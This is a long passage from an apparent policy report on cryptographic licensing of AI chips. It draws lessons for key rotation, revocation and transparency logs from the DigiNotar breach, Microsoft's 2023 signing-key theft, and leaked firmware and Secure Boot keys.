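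Withdrawing trust worked because the Dutch government already used six other certificate companies, so most organizations only had to obtain and install a replacement. Owners of licensed chips would have no alternative unless their chips had accepted a second authority from the start. The cabinet similarly proposed putting several certificates in each of its own systems so that operators could switch quickly.

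Dutch organizations could also refuse the update, and some did because they judged an outage a bigger risk to them than a forgery. The owner of a chip with the authority's public key in its silicon would not have that choice once the chip's licenses ran out.

Petrie's 2024 design puts the key in firmware, so the chipmaker would be in Microsoft's position. Firmware that dropped a stolen key would also cancel every genuine license that owners had stored. The chipmaker could avoid this by first issuing a release that accepted both the old key and a new one, then dropping the old key after owners had collected new licenses. Forged licenses would keep working in the meantime, just as Dutch computers accepted DigiNotar's certificates by default for an extra week.

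The Dutch telecoms regulator ended DigiNotar's registration for legally binding signatures on September 14, and a court declared the company bankrupt on September 20. VASCO had said that the breach would have little material effect on its business, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*.

Van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, attributes the scale of the crisis partly to the lack of an effective plan for limiting the damage. The state had to improvise its takeover of a private company within hours. If a company signed chip licenses, governments would need to decide in advance who would run its servers after a bankruptcy, since the chips would stop working within days of the servers shutting down.

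### Why browsers stopped asking the authorities

Under the web's original rules, the certificate authority was responsible for revoking certificates. It published a signed list of revoked certificates for browsers to download, and ran a server that browsers could query about a single certificate using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

Both methods assume that the authority knows what it has signed. DigiNotar's server returned "good" 654,313 times for the forged google.com certificate, because under the standard that answer meant only that the authority had not revoked the serial number. On September 1, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar made the server return "revoked" for any serial number missing from a list of known certificates. This disabled the remaining forgeries in browsers that made the check, without anyone having to find them. Since 2013, the industry's rules have forbidden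 "good" answers for certificates an authority never issued.

Most browsers accepted a certificate if the status server did not respond. An attacker able to impersonate Google could usually block the request to that server too, so the check was least reliable against the people it was meant to stop. Browser makers tolerated this because, if browsers had required an answer, a failure of one authority's server would have blocked every site that used its certificates.

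Browser makers instead put lists of revoked certificates in their own updates. In 2012 Google stopped Chrome from making most online requests for a certificate's status (OCSP requests) and began sending it a short list of important revocations. Mozilla started a similar list for Firefox in 2015 and in 2025 added a compressed one that covers nearly all revoked web certificates. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues more certificates than anyone else, closed its OCSP servers in August 2025, partly because each request showed which site someone was visiting.

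A browser that can't find out whether a certificate has been revoked loads the page anyway, but a remotely licensed chip that gets no license stops. Browser makers rejected the stricter option because they thought occasionally accepting a revoked certificate was better than depending on the authorities' servers every day. Supporters of licensing would have to argue that an unauthorized AI chip is so much more dangerous than a forged certificate that the opposite choice is right.

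According to Computerwoche's *Microsoft patches SSL security threat*, newer versions of Windows checked for changes to their list of trusted authorities every seven days, while Windows XP had a fixed list and needed a patch. A patch could not change a key built into a chip's silicon.

Microsoft needed several attempts to find every key to block, even on ordinary computers. It removed two DigiNotar root certificates on August 29 and moved to block the rest a week later. It then found that other authorities had vouched for DigiNotar, and announced that it was blocking six more certificates, which Entrust and GTE had signed (*More on DigiNotar Certificates, and September Bulletins*, 2011). If several licensing authorities could vouch for one another, a chipmaker would need to find all of those signatures before it could shut one authority out.

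Chrome's extra check on Google's sites resembles a key built into a chip, since both accept signatures only from chosen signers. The check was practical for Google because it made both the browser and the sites and could fix a mistake with an update. Browser makers later let any website limit which keys visitors' browsers would accept for it, a feature called public key pinning, and some sites locked out their own visitors. *Smashing Magazine*, a web design publication, did this in 2016 when it replaced an expiring certificate and returning readers' browsers rejected the new one. Google removed the feature from Chrome a few years later, partly because of this risk.

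### Public logs

A forged certificate is dangerous as long as nobody knows it exists. In late 2011, two Google engineers, Ben Laurie and Adam Langley, proposed a remedy that became Certificate Transparency. An authority submits each certificate to transparency logs, whose operators return signed timestamps as a promise to publish it, normally within 24 hours. The authority attaches these timestamps to the certificate, and Chrome has required them for all newly issued certificates since spring 2018.

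Each log is a Merkle tree. The operator computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of every entry, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on up to a single root hash, which it signs. The operator can prove that a certificate is in a log of about a billion entries by supplying only 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. An operator that deleted an entry could not produce that proof for anyone who had kept the earlier root hash.

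With such logs in 2011, the intruder would have had to either publish the google.com certificate, where Google could have seen it within about a day, or leave it out and have Chrome reject it. Instead, the certificate stayed valid for 50 days. Logs only help if someone checks them, however. The internet company Cloudflare did not learn until September 2025 that a Croatian authority, Fina, had been issuing unauthorized certificates for Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 address since February 2024, although all twelve had been in public logs.

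Chips could use the same method without a network connection. Each license would carry the log's timestamp, which the chip would check against a second public key. Someone who stole the license-signing key would then have to steal the log's key as well or publish every forged license in the log. Losing the log's key could also stop chips, though, so a design would need several logs and might accept timestamps from any two. Chrome applies a similar rule to certificates.

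It is less obvious who would read a log of licenses. Under the 2024 design, entries would name individual chips, so an owner could look for licenses it had never requested, including forged ones with numbers high enough to make a chip reject genuine licenses. But the owner might find the entry too late, because the timestamp is only a promise to publish and the chip could accept the license at once. Making the chip wait for proof of publication would give owners time to react but also delay legitimate renewals.

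A public log would also show rivals how many chips a company was running. The 2025 design mostly avoids this problem, because a random nonce means nothing to anyone except the chip that generated it and the people who handled the request. But for the same reason, only the authority could check the log, by comparing it with its own records.

### Withdrawing trust by date

Browser makers had to deal with DigiNotar quickly, but they have since removed much larger authorities slowly. In 2015 Symantec accounted for more than 30% of valid web certificates. That September, Google found in the public logs that Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission, as part of internal testing. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, used the logs to find more improper certificates. Google eventually concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partner companies that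 had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec disputed this and said 127 were improper.

In September 2017, Google settled on a timetable that required Symantec to hand over the issuing of new certificates to another authority by December 1. Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 starting in spring 2018, and the rest starting that October. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert. In October 2018, Mozilla postponed the final step in Firefox because more than 1% of the million most popular sites had still not switched, despite a year's notice.

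A timetable of that length works for removing a careless authority, but it is too slow when a key has been stolen, because the thief could keep forging certificates until the last day. The removal of Entrust in 2024 shows how to avoid choosing between a fast removal and a less disruptive one.

Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates, citing years of broken commitments. Earlier that year Entrust had been slow to revoke more than 26,000 certificates that broke industry rules, partly because it did not want to disrupt customers. Chrome kept accepting Entrust certificates with log timestamps up to November 11, 2024 and rejected later ones by default. Existing certificates worked until they expired, so no site went down on the cutoff date. Entrust could not evade the rule by backdating certificates, because independent logs supplied the dates.

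In 2011 the same rule would have solved much of the Dutch problem. With trustworthy logs, browsers could have kept accepting the certificates that DigiNotar issued before July 10 and rejected the rest. Without them, nobody could tell which certificates were issued before that date.

After a theft, a chipmaker could release firmware containing the log's root hash from just before the theft. Owners would present each stored license with a short proof that it was in the log by then. The chip would accept those licenses and reject anything else signed with the stolen key, without needing a trustworthy clock. Petrie's designs do not include this, and like any firmware fix, it would not work on chips with the key in silicon or chips whose owners refused the update.

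On the web, Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft each keep a list of certificate authorities they trust and can remove one without its consent, which benefits their users. If a government agency signed chip licenses, only the chipmaker it regulated could remove its key, and doing so without the agency's agreement would probably be illegal.

### Certificates that expire sooner

The forged google.com certificate was valid for two years. Because revocation is unreliable, browser makers have pushed for shorter certificate lifetimes, which reduce the need for it. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 in stages. The limit fell to 200 days on March 15, 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Let's Encrypt already offers certificates that last about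 six days.

Under the 47-day limit, the forged certificate would have expired on August 26, 2011, three days before DigiNotar revoked it and after more than three weeks of mass use. A six-day certificate would have expired in mid-July, before the mass use began. The intruder would have needed continued access to DigiNotar to make another, and the last traces of the intruder on its network date from July 24.

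Short certificate or license lifetimes limit the damage from a single forgery, and from an intruder who can use the issuing key only while inside the authority's network. They give less protection if a thief copies the key, because the thief can then make a new certificate or license whenever the last one expires.

Chip licenses in Petrie's designs are already shorter than the web's new limits on certificate lifetimes, and they have a harsher effect when they expire. A website with an expired certificate keeps running, and visitors can often click past the browser's warning. Frequent renewal became practical on the web only after Let's Encrypt and others automated it, and automating renewal would be difficult for chips with no network connection.

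The web's cautious approach also depended on being able to withdraw trust slowly. Replacing DigiNotar's certificates took 59 days, while the license in Petrie's 2024 example lasts a little under eight days. To keep chips running through a 59-day interruption, the authority would have to let owners store eight licenses per chip. An owner could then keep computing for about two months after the authority decided to stop them.

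## Microsoft, 2023: one stolen signing key and a rotation that had stopped

Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen key only if the issuer keeps replacing its keys, a practice called key rotation. In 2021 Microsoft stopped rotating one set of its keys after an outage linked to the process. Two years later, hackers used a key from that set, created in 2016, to read the email of senior American officials.

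The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest account of the incident. The US Department of Homeland Security convened the board, a panel of federal officials and private security experts. The board interviewed 20 organizations, including Microsoft, and concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft calls the hackers Storm-0558 and describes them as a China-based espionage group.

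### What the key could open

When a user signs in to an email account, an identity service checks the password and issues a token, a message that names the user and is signed with a private key. The mail server checks the signature against a list of public keys and opens the mailbox. Anyone with the private key can make a token for any user without knowing the password. Tokens work much like chip licenses in this respect.

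Microsoft ran separate identity systems for consumers and for organizations, each with its own keys. The stolen key belonged to the consumer system and should have opened only personal accounts, such as Hotmail. But Microsoft had responded to customer requests by publishing both systems' public keys at a single address, without adequately updating the software libraries that check tokens. As a result, some programs, including its business mail service, Exchange Online, accepted a signature from any key on the combined list. The consumer key could therefore open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox.

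The hackers used the key selectively, reading mail at 22 organizations and in 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft was confident that they had entered only Exchange Online, but the board noted that the key could also have given them access to other applications that relied on Microsoft's sign-in system.

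### A customer's logs

Microsoft did not notice the forged tokens, whose signatures were valid. The State Department detected the intrusion on June 15, 2023, a month after the first known access. It paid for a premium service that logged access to its mailboxes, and its security staff had written rules that compared the programs reading each mailbox with the usual pattern. One rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", produced several alerts on June 16. The rule had raised false alarms before, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

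Few if any other victims had bought the log. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft a week later that it had been breached. It could not examine the earlier activity because Microsoft had not collected that log for customers without the premium service.

Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or infected devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, following Microsoft's initial advice, spent two days gathering victims' devices. On June 26 Microsoft realized that the tokens carried signatures from an old consumer key. (The board's timeline has Microsoft invalidating that key on June 24, two days earlier, and does not explain the order.)

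Invalidating the key also made the forgeries easier to find. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with it, so any new signature had to come from the hackers, who kept trying to use it. Microsoft could cut them off quickly because it controlled the servers that checked the tokens. It cleared stored copies of the old credentials, and the hackers almost immediately went back to phishing.

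### A theft nobody could trace

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, ranging from an insider to a quantum computer that could break its cryptography. In September 2023 it announced a probable explanation. The consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021, and a snapshot of its memory containing the key had ended up on a less protected network. Storm-0558, which had broken into an engineer's account in 2021, could have found it there.

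Microsoft soon realized that it had no evidence of any snapshot containing the key. It told the board so in November but did not correct its public account until March 2024. The correction still gave as its "leading hypothesis" that operational errors had let the key leave the protected system (quoted in Help Net Security, *A "cascade" of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes*, 2024). In April 2025 Microsoft's security chief, Charlie Bell, still referred to methods "we suspect" the hackers used (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing*, 2025).

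The board considered a theft by unknown means far more serious than one by known means, because the victim cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness that the thieves used. Microsoft replaced its other signing keys and issued the new ones from infrastructure it considered safer. A licensing authority with only one signing facility would have to choose between making a new key there, where thieves might steal it too, and letting chips run out of licenses while it investigated. Reserve licenses would give it time to build a second facility.

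### Why Microsoft stopped rotating

The consumer identity system was more than 20 years old, and staff rotated its keys infrequently and by hand. Microsoft had automated rotation in the business system and intended to do the same for consumers, but had not done so by 2021. That year, a major cloud outage linked to the manual process led it to stop rotating consumer keys entirely. It also had no automatic alert for old keys.

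Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. It told the board that it had postponed this because of unexpected difficulties in strengthening the consumer key systems. The key still worked more than two years after its planned retirement.

According to the board, the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating by hand, finished automating the process, or set up an alert for aging keys. The halt in rotation kept the stolen key useful, but it may have played no part in the theft, which could have happened at any time after 2016.

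Rotating a signing key can lock customers out if the issuer starts signing with the new key before every device or server accepts it, or withdraws the old key while some still depend on it. Customers notice either mistake immediately, whereas an old key causes no visible trouble until someone misuses it. Managers who have just been through an outage therefore have a strong incentive to postpone the next rotation, and Microsoft had nothing to force rotation to resume.

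A licensing authority would have an even stronger incentive than Microsoft to postpone key rotation, because a failed rotation could stop thousands of chips. If owners held a week's reserve of licenses signed with the old key, and chips still accepted them, the authority would have a week to fix the mistake. It could also switch a few chips to the new key first. Petrie worried that owners would hoard licenses, but without reserves, the authority might become too afraid of lockout to change its keys.

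### The board's advice and Microsoft's response

Google, Amazon and Oracle had already adopted defenses that Microsoft lacked. Google recorded most of the credentials it issued in a database, so it could reject any it had not issued, and rotated keys automatically where possible. Amazon gave each customer's users separate keys and had them sign individual requests, so a signature authorized only one action. Oracle required a separate key pair for each customer.

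The board made 25 recommendations, many of them for all cloud companies. Those most relevant to signing keys were to:

- rotate keys automatically and often, for example monthly, and monitor the system that does it;
- limit each key to a small group, such as one customer;
- keep private keys in isolated systems, such as hardware security modules;
- record every token at issue and check the record when someone presents the token;
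- log all access to private keys, and keep the logs for as long as the key is in use and at least two years after it expires.

It also wanted cloud companies to stop charging extra for security logs and to correct false public statements promptly.

Microsoft announced a security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. SecurityWeek quoted Bell describing the program's plans for automated key rotation "with no potential for human access". In September 2024 Microsoft said that both identity systems now generated, stored and automatically rotated their signing keys in a hardware security module service, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. By April 2025 Microsoft had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which keep data encrypted even while processing it, and was moving the business service too.

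A hardware security module would have made the 2016 key much harder to copy, but not much harder to misuse, as the DigiNotar break-in had shown. The confidential virtual machines matter because they protect the software that requests signatures as well as the key.

Microsoft reported in November 2025 that it had moved about 95% of the machines that sign business tokens. Standard libraries checked more than 94% of those tokens, which reduces the risk that another program will accept the wrong kind of key. Microsoft also said it kept security logs from its production infrastructure for two years. It had divided up many types of signing key, but did not say how finely.

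Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) listed three of the program's objectives as fully met, three as nearly complete and twelve as making significant progress. A companion post, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), reported 98.7% isolation of credentials that could let an intruder cross from one Microsoft environment to another. It also set a goal of moving critical products to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2029. A chip whose signature algorithm is fixed in silicon could not be switched to a new one.

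All these figures come from Microsoft. The board had recommended that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, check each year which practices the major providers had adopted and publish the results.

### Limiting what one license key can sign

Microsoft's separation of consumer and business keys depended on the software that checked tokens, which failed to enforce it. The batch keys that Petrie recommends for chips could fail in the same way. If a chipmaker put every batch's public key into one firmware release, and the firmware did not check that the key matched the chip's batch, a thief with one private key could license all the chips. A chip that contained only its own batch's public key could not accept a license signed with another batch's key. Each batch would also need its own signing server, since an intruder on a shared one could use every key.

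### Retiring a key without a clock

Microsoft could retire a key by removing it from the lists on its own servers. A chip without a network connection or a trustworthy clock could instead limit how long it accepts a key by using the increasing license IDs from Petrie's 2024 design.

The chip would contain only the public half of a root key, and the authority would keep the private half offline. The root key would certify each issuing key for a limited range of license IDs, and every license would include that certificate. If each range covered 12 IDs and the chip refused any allowance above the 10<sup>15</sup> cycles in Petrie's example, someone who stole one issuing key could run a smuggled chip for at most about 93 days of continuous work. The chip would then need a license from the next key. This limit would work without a firmware update or the owner's cooperation.

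It would also limit the damage from a forged license with a very high number. The forger could not use a number above the stolen key's range, so the authority could restore the chip with a license from the next range.

Neither of Petrie's designs includes this arrangement, and it could not work with the main 2025 design's random nonces, because they have no order. The arrangement would also make rotation compulsory, because an authority that postponed its next key, as Microsoft did, would eventually lock out every chip. The authority could avoid this by certifying several issuing keys in advance and letting owners store licenses from the next range. But it would then have more keys to protect, and a thief who took two of them would gain six months.

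### Finding signatures the authority never made

Google's servers can check a credential against a database before granting access. The board noted that outside services relying on a cloud provider's sign-in cannot do this. A chip without a network connection could not either, so a licensing authority would have to look for forgeries after chips had used them.

Chips could report a hash of each complete license they had used, which the authority would compare with hashes of those it had issued. Comparing only license IDs would miss a forgery that copied the ID of a genuine license but increased the allowance. If a chip had enough protected memory to keep a lifetime total of clock cycles, the authority could also check that total against the allowances it had granted. Both checks would still depend on accurate reports from the chips.

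Retiring issuing keys would help here too. After chips had used the last genuine license from an old key, any further license signed with it would be a forgery. Reserve licenses would delay that point, because a chip might legitimately use one months after the authority signed it.

Some cloud providers hide proprietary data in their tokens as a mark that forgers might not know to copy. The board thought such marks useful as a warning but not something to rely on. A licensing authority could add a short code to each license, computed with a second secret stored separately from the signing key. The chip would ignore the code, but inspectors who seized a smuggled chip could check it on any license still in storage. They could then identify a forgery even if an intruder had altered the authority's records, as one did at DigiNotar.

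If each chip kept a list of the licenses it had accepted, rightful owners could look for forgeries without a public transparency log. But the board heard that few organizations analyzed the mailbox log in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to, so a licensing authority could not rely on its customers to check the lists.

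## Leaked firmware keys and the difficulty of revoking them

Microsoft could revoke its stolen key by changing only its own servers, but a chipmaker that lost control of its firmware-signing key would have to change what chips in other companies' data centers accept. No AI chipmaker is known to have lost control of such a key, but several hardware companies have lost control of similar ones.

### Nvidia's expired certificates

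In early 2022 a hacking group called LAPSUS$ stole data from Nvidia and began publishing it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*, the stolen data was supposedly a terabyte and included hardware schematics, firmware and drivers (the software through which an operating system controls a device). The data also included two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. Within days, other people were signing malware with them. Threatpost reported signed copies of Mimikatz, which extracts stored passwords, along with remote-access tools and a Windows driver.

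The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018. Windows normally rejects drivers signed with an expired certificate, but according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*, it accepted these because its rules are looser for certificates issued before July 29, 2015. Microsoft presumably wanted old drivers to keep working. Windows 10 had tightened the rules for PCs that use Secure Boot, which is why *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* describes older systems as the ones at risk.

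These certificates were for signing Windows software, not the firmware inside Nvidia's GPUs, so they would not have helped anyone bypass a license check in the chip. They do show that an expiry date offers little protection if the device ignores it. Expired certificates are also common in PC firmware. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, scanned 21,610 firmware images that use a particular Intel integrity check and found an expired certificate in more than 67% of them, which they judged harmless in itself.

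### MSI's keys and the fuses that match them

In April 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message attacked MSI, a Taiwanese maker of laptops and motherboards, and demanded $4 million. Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* reports that the group started releasing the data, saying MSI had decided not to pay. Matrosov and Pagani, of the firmware security company Binarly, counted 27 private keys in the data that were used to sign firmware images for 57 MSI products. The data also included four private keys for Intel Boot Guard, which covered 116 devices.

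Boot Guard checks a PC's firmware at startup, as secure boot would on a licensed chip. The computer maker generates the key pair, as Intel emphasized in a statement carried by TechRadar's *Intel investigating BootGuard security key leak following MSI hack*. In the factory, the maker burns a hash of its public key into fuses in the hardware. When the machine starts, it hashes the public key stored with the firmware and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. It uses that key to check the firmware only if the two hashes match. Makers burn a hash rather than the key because a typical hash has 256 bits, while the most common kind of public key has 2,048 or more.

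Nobody can overwrite the old hash with a new one, because burning a fuse is permanent. Burning more fuses would leave a value that matches no existing key, and the machine would never start again. In Duo's *Intel BootGuard firmware signing keys found in MSI data leak*, Binarly chief executive Alex Matrosov says such keys are "very hard to revoke or change" for this reason.

MSI could therefore do little for the machines it had already sold. After the attack, it urged customers to download firmware only from its own website. That advice is sensible for people who want genuine firmware, but the owner of a smuggled chip would want unofficial firmware.

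Two years later, Matrosov and Pagani still found leaked Boot Guard keys in newly released firmware. To fix an old model's firmware, its maker has to sign the update with the key that matches the model's fuses, even after that key becomes public. A 2022 leak also exposed five Boot Guard keys that covered 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. In 2025 Binarly found two private keys in a firmware update package for Clevo computers, then found 15 Gigabyte firmware images that relied on them.

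### Test keys in finished products

Binarly's July 2024 report *PKfail* describes a key that should never have reached customers. On a PC, Secure Boot extends the signature check from the firmware to the software that starts the operating system. The firmware keeps a list of the certificates and programs it accepts and a list of those it forbids. Anyone with the private half of the platform key can take control of both lists.

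American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware to many PC makers, generated a test platform key, probably expecting each maker to replace it. Many never did, although Techzine notes that the key's certificate contained the words "DO NOT TRUST" and "DO NOT SHIP". Users had asked about the label online, and the problem had been public since 2016. The private half of one such key leaked in 2023. Binarly found untrusted platform keys in hundreds of products. According to Candid.Technology, they were in more than 10% of the firmware images Binarly scanned, the oldest from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024.

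This mistake could be fixed because PCs store the platform key in memory that firmware can rewrite. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, advised owners to update their firmware and pointed them to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the key. Matrosov and Pagani saw the share of affected devices fall sharply after the report, and by May 2025 they had found no affected devices released that year.

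Binarly had less success with Supermicro. The controllers that manage some of Supermicro's servers were running software signed with another test key marked "DO NOT TRUST", and the matching public key appeared to be in memory that can be written only once. Supermicro rejected the report, saying that the key had not leaked and that it guarded the key as well as its production keys. Binarly agreed that the key had not leaked but disputed that it was as well guarded. Months later the newest firmware still used the test key. If the public key is in write-once memory, Supermicro could not easily have changed it on servers it had already sold.

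Attackers don't always need to steal a key. Google researchers found that AMD processors checked their microcode, the internal code that determines how a processor carries out instructions, with an example key printed in a US government standard. Anyone who recognized the key could forge an update. AMD responded with updates for its server and desktop processors. A licensed chip could have the same kind of mistake in its license check, and if the key was part of the silicon, auditors would have to catch it before production.

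The number of products that share a key determines how far a leak spreads. MSI's four leaked Boot Guard keys covered an average of 29 devices each. Matrosov and Pagani counted 154 different platform keys in Lenovo's firmware from 2021 to 2024, and six in Acer's. Using more keys limits the damage from any one leak but gives the maker more to store and track. Petrie's batch keys would bring the same trade-off to licensing.

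### Why Microsoft has not finished a revocation it began in 2023

A chipmaker sometimes has to make devices reject software that it signed itself, because someone has found a security flaw in it. Microsoft has been trying to do this on PCs since May 2023 in response to BlackLotus, malicious software that loads before Windows. BlackLotus gets past Secure Boot by exploiting flawed versions of the Windows boot manager, the program that starts the operating system. Microsoft could repair the boot manager, but because the old versions have genuine signatures, an attacker could reinstall one on any PC whose firmware did not yet forbid it.

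Microsoft released the repair on May 9, 2023, but left the protection switched off. It planned to revoke the old boot managers on all Windows devices in the first quarter of 2024, according to its *Guidance related to Secure Boot Manager changes associated with CVE-2023-24932* (2023). Microsoft phased in the change because a PC that rejected its old boot manager before receiving a working replacement would not start.

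In April 2024 Microsoft decided to forbid the 2011 certificate that had signed all the flawed boot managers, instead of listing them one by one. A single entry would block every old boot manager, including those on recovery drives, installation discs and the servers from which companies start PCs over a network. *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers* (Ogbuanya, 2024) explained the change to system administrators, and in June Microsoft added a note that it was reconsidering the timetable.

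Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) sets out four steps for organizations that don't want to wait:

1. Add a new 2023 certificate to the firmware's accepted list and install a boot manager signed with it.
2. Verify that both changes have worked.
3. Put the 2011 certificate on the forbidden list.
4. Raise the minimum boot manager version stored in the firmware, which works like a rollback counter.

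Microsoft designed the changes so that administrators cannot apply them in the wrong order. It also warned that reformatting the disk does not undo the revocation, which stays in place for as long as the device uses Secure Boot.

Even when the steps were done in the right order, the change caused problems on some machines. Some PC firmware failed to update the lists. Microsoft blocked the change on certain HP machines until their owners installed newer firmware, and on devices with Qualcomm firmware because of known faults. Some virtual machines running on VMware's software would not start afterwards. Other computers required the recovery key to their encrypted disks. Microsoft said in its guidance for organizations that it could not test every combination of hardware and firmware, and advised them to try the change on at least one device of each type.

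In late August 2026 Microsoft still had no date for making the revocation compulsory, and it had promised at least six months' notice. The earliest possible date was therefore late February 2027, three years and nine months after the repair.

Microsoft was able to wait partly because BlackLotus needs administrator rights or physical access to a PC, which most attackers lack. The owner of a smuggled AI chip has both, so an authority would be under much more pressure to revoke quickly, with a greater risk of disabling chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

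If a PC no longer starts after a revocation, Microsoft tells the owner to turn off Secure Boot, reset its keys to the factory settings, restore the boot files, and turn Secure Boot on again. A similar switch on a licensed chip would let any owner turn off the license check, but without one, a failed revocation could brick the chip.

### The certificates that expired in 2026

While that revocation stalled, the 2011 certificates were nearing expiry. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* gives an expiry date of June 24, 2026 for the certificate used to sign changes to the accepted and forbidden lists, and October 19 for the one used to sign the Windows boot loader. A third, which Microsoft used to sign other companies' boot software, expired on June 27.

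PCs kept booting after their Secure Boot certificates expired, as Microsoft had predicted. Centrum.cz's *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026* (2026) reported no mass outage in June, and Fakti's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* described machines that still booted normally after the October expiry. PC firmware does not refuse an old boot manager merely because the certificate behind it has expired. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a PC without the 2023 certificates still gets ordinary Windows updates but can no longer receive new boot managers, additions to the forbidden list, or repairs to the earliest stage of start-up.

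The replacement was slower and less tidy. HP and Lenovo executives described joint preparations in Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026), and Microsoft released the new certificates gradually, starting with models on which it was confident they would work. In July it blocked the update on some devices after failures, and Collins's *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (2026) warned that older machines without support from their makers might never get it. On November 11, @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026) reported that the rollout was still under way and that the update had sent some PCs into disk-encryption recovery. Mynavi News' *Windows 11、11月更新プログラムで何が変わる* (2026) reported that installation media could also fail to start if administrators left out a file that Secure Boot needs. Microsoft had not said how many PCs still lacked the new certificates.

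Expiry caused little trouble because it did not revoke anything. In March 2026, an administrator asked on a Microsoft forum about a setting to forbid the 2011 certificates. Jason Sandys, a Microsoft employee, replied that forbidding them at that point "would completely break Windows", because Windows still relied on start-up components signed with them. He added the next day that Microsoft recommended forbidding the boot loader's certificate in the long run.

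Because of the same leniency, boot software forged with a stolen private key for the boot loader's certificate would have kept working after October 19 on every PC that had not forbidden the certificate. Microsoft faces a stricter deadline in 2027, when it replaces the certificates behind Windows Update. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* that PCs that miss the change could stop receiving security fixes.

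Aarne and Petrie take the strict approach with their security processors, whose firmware would expire after perhaps three months and lock the device. Microsoft had three years to replace its certificates and did not finish. A chipmaker would have an easier job because it would support a few models in professionally run data centers, while Microsoft depends on firmware from dozens of PC makers. But an accelerator that missed its update would stop working, whereas a PC that missed Microsoft's change lost some protection.

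### How many keys a chip can hold

A chipmaker can prepare for a leak by storing hashes of several public keys in each chip, with a revocation fuse for each key. If one private key leaked, the maker would sign its next firmware release with another, and that release would burn the fuse for the leaked key. The chip would then reject everything signed with the leaked key.

The maker must choose the number of keys before it makes the chip. A finished accelerator with 100 unused fuse bits could not hold even one more 256-bit hash. The designer could save fuses by building the hashes permanently into the silicon, so that each key needed only one fuse to retire it. A chip with four keys could then survive three leaks, but retiring the fourth key would leave it with no firmware it could accept.

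The chip also needs a rule about who may burn these fuses. If any firmware release signed with a valid key could burn them, a thief with one key could retire all the others and lock out the chipmaker. Requiring a spare key to authorize each retirement would prevent this, provided the chipmaker kept the spares where the same thief could not reach them. The chip should also block the retirement of its last key.

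PCs have more room, but it is still limited, because makers and Microsoft store the accepted and forbidden lists in a small amount of memory on the motherboard. The lists will need more of it when Secure Boot moves to signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. Linington, in *Microsoft documents Windows 11 27H2 with PQC UEFI Secure Boot*, reports a requirement of 256 kilobytes of this memory ahead of a default rollout in 2028. Keeping separate copies of a list also causes errors. Matrosov and Pagani found that the copy on the website of the UEFI Forum, the industry body behind the PC firmware standard, had lacked some of Microsoft's entries for more than six months. Any manufacturer that used it left its customers open to a publicly known attack.

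Nvidia has published little about how its data center chips revoke firmware keys. The passage that Petrie quotes from the H100 product brief lists key revocation among the functions of the companion device that checks the GPU's firmware, but it does not say how many keys there are, who can revoke one, or whether the owner has to cooperate. Nvidia's ability to recover from a leak would depend on those details. Because the checker is a separate component, a technician might be able to replace it if a revocation failed, which would be cheaper than replacing the GPU. Someone trying to evade the check might also be able to replace it, unless the GPU verifies the firmware itself as well.

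### After a chipmaker loses its firmware key

If a fire or a mistake destroyed the firmware signing key, the chipmaker could sign its next release with a spare key, provided its chips accepted the spare.

Theft is harder to deal with. The maker could use a new key for chips it had not yet built, and move existing chips to a spare key if they had one. Following Microsoft's order of steps, it would have to install the new firmware on every chip, replace the copies that owners keep for emergencies, and only then burn the fuse to revoke the stolen key. The thief's firmware would work until then, but burning the fuse early would put at risk any chips that had missed a step. Unlike a bad revocation on a PC, which the owner can reset, a burned fuse is permanent.

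Raising the rollback counter would not help. The counter blocks a flawed release because that release has a fixed, low version number, but a thief who can sign firmware can give the new firmware any version number.

The licensing authority could push honest owners to update by refusing new licenses to any chip that had not proved it no longer accepted the stolen key. If licenses lasted eight days, most legitimate chips would probably update within two weeks. Microsoft's experience suggests that the update would fail on some chips, which would then be locked out. The proof would also have to come from a part of the chip that firmware signed with the stolen key could not change, since malicious firmware could otherwise report that it was genuine.

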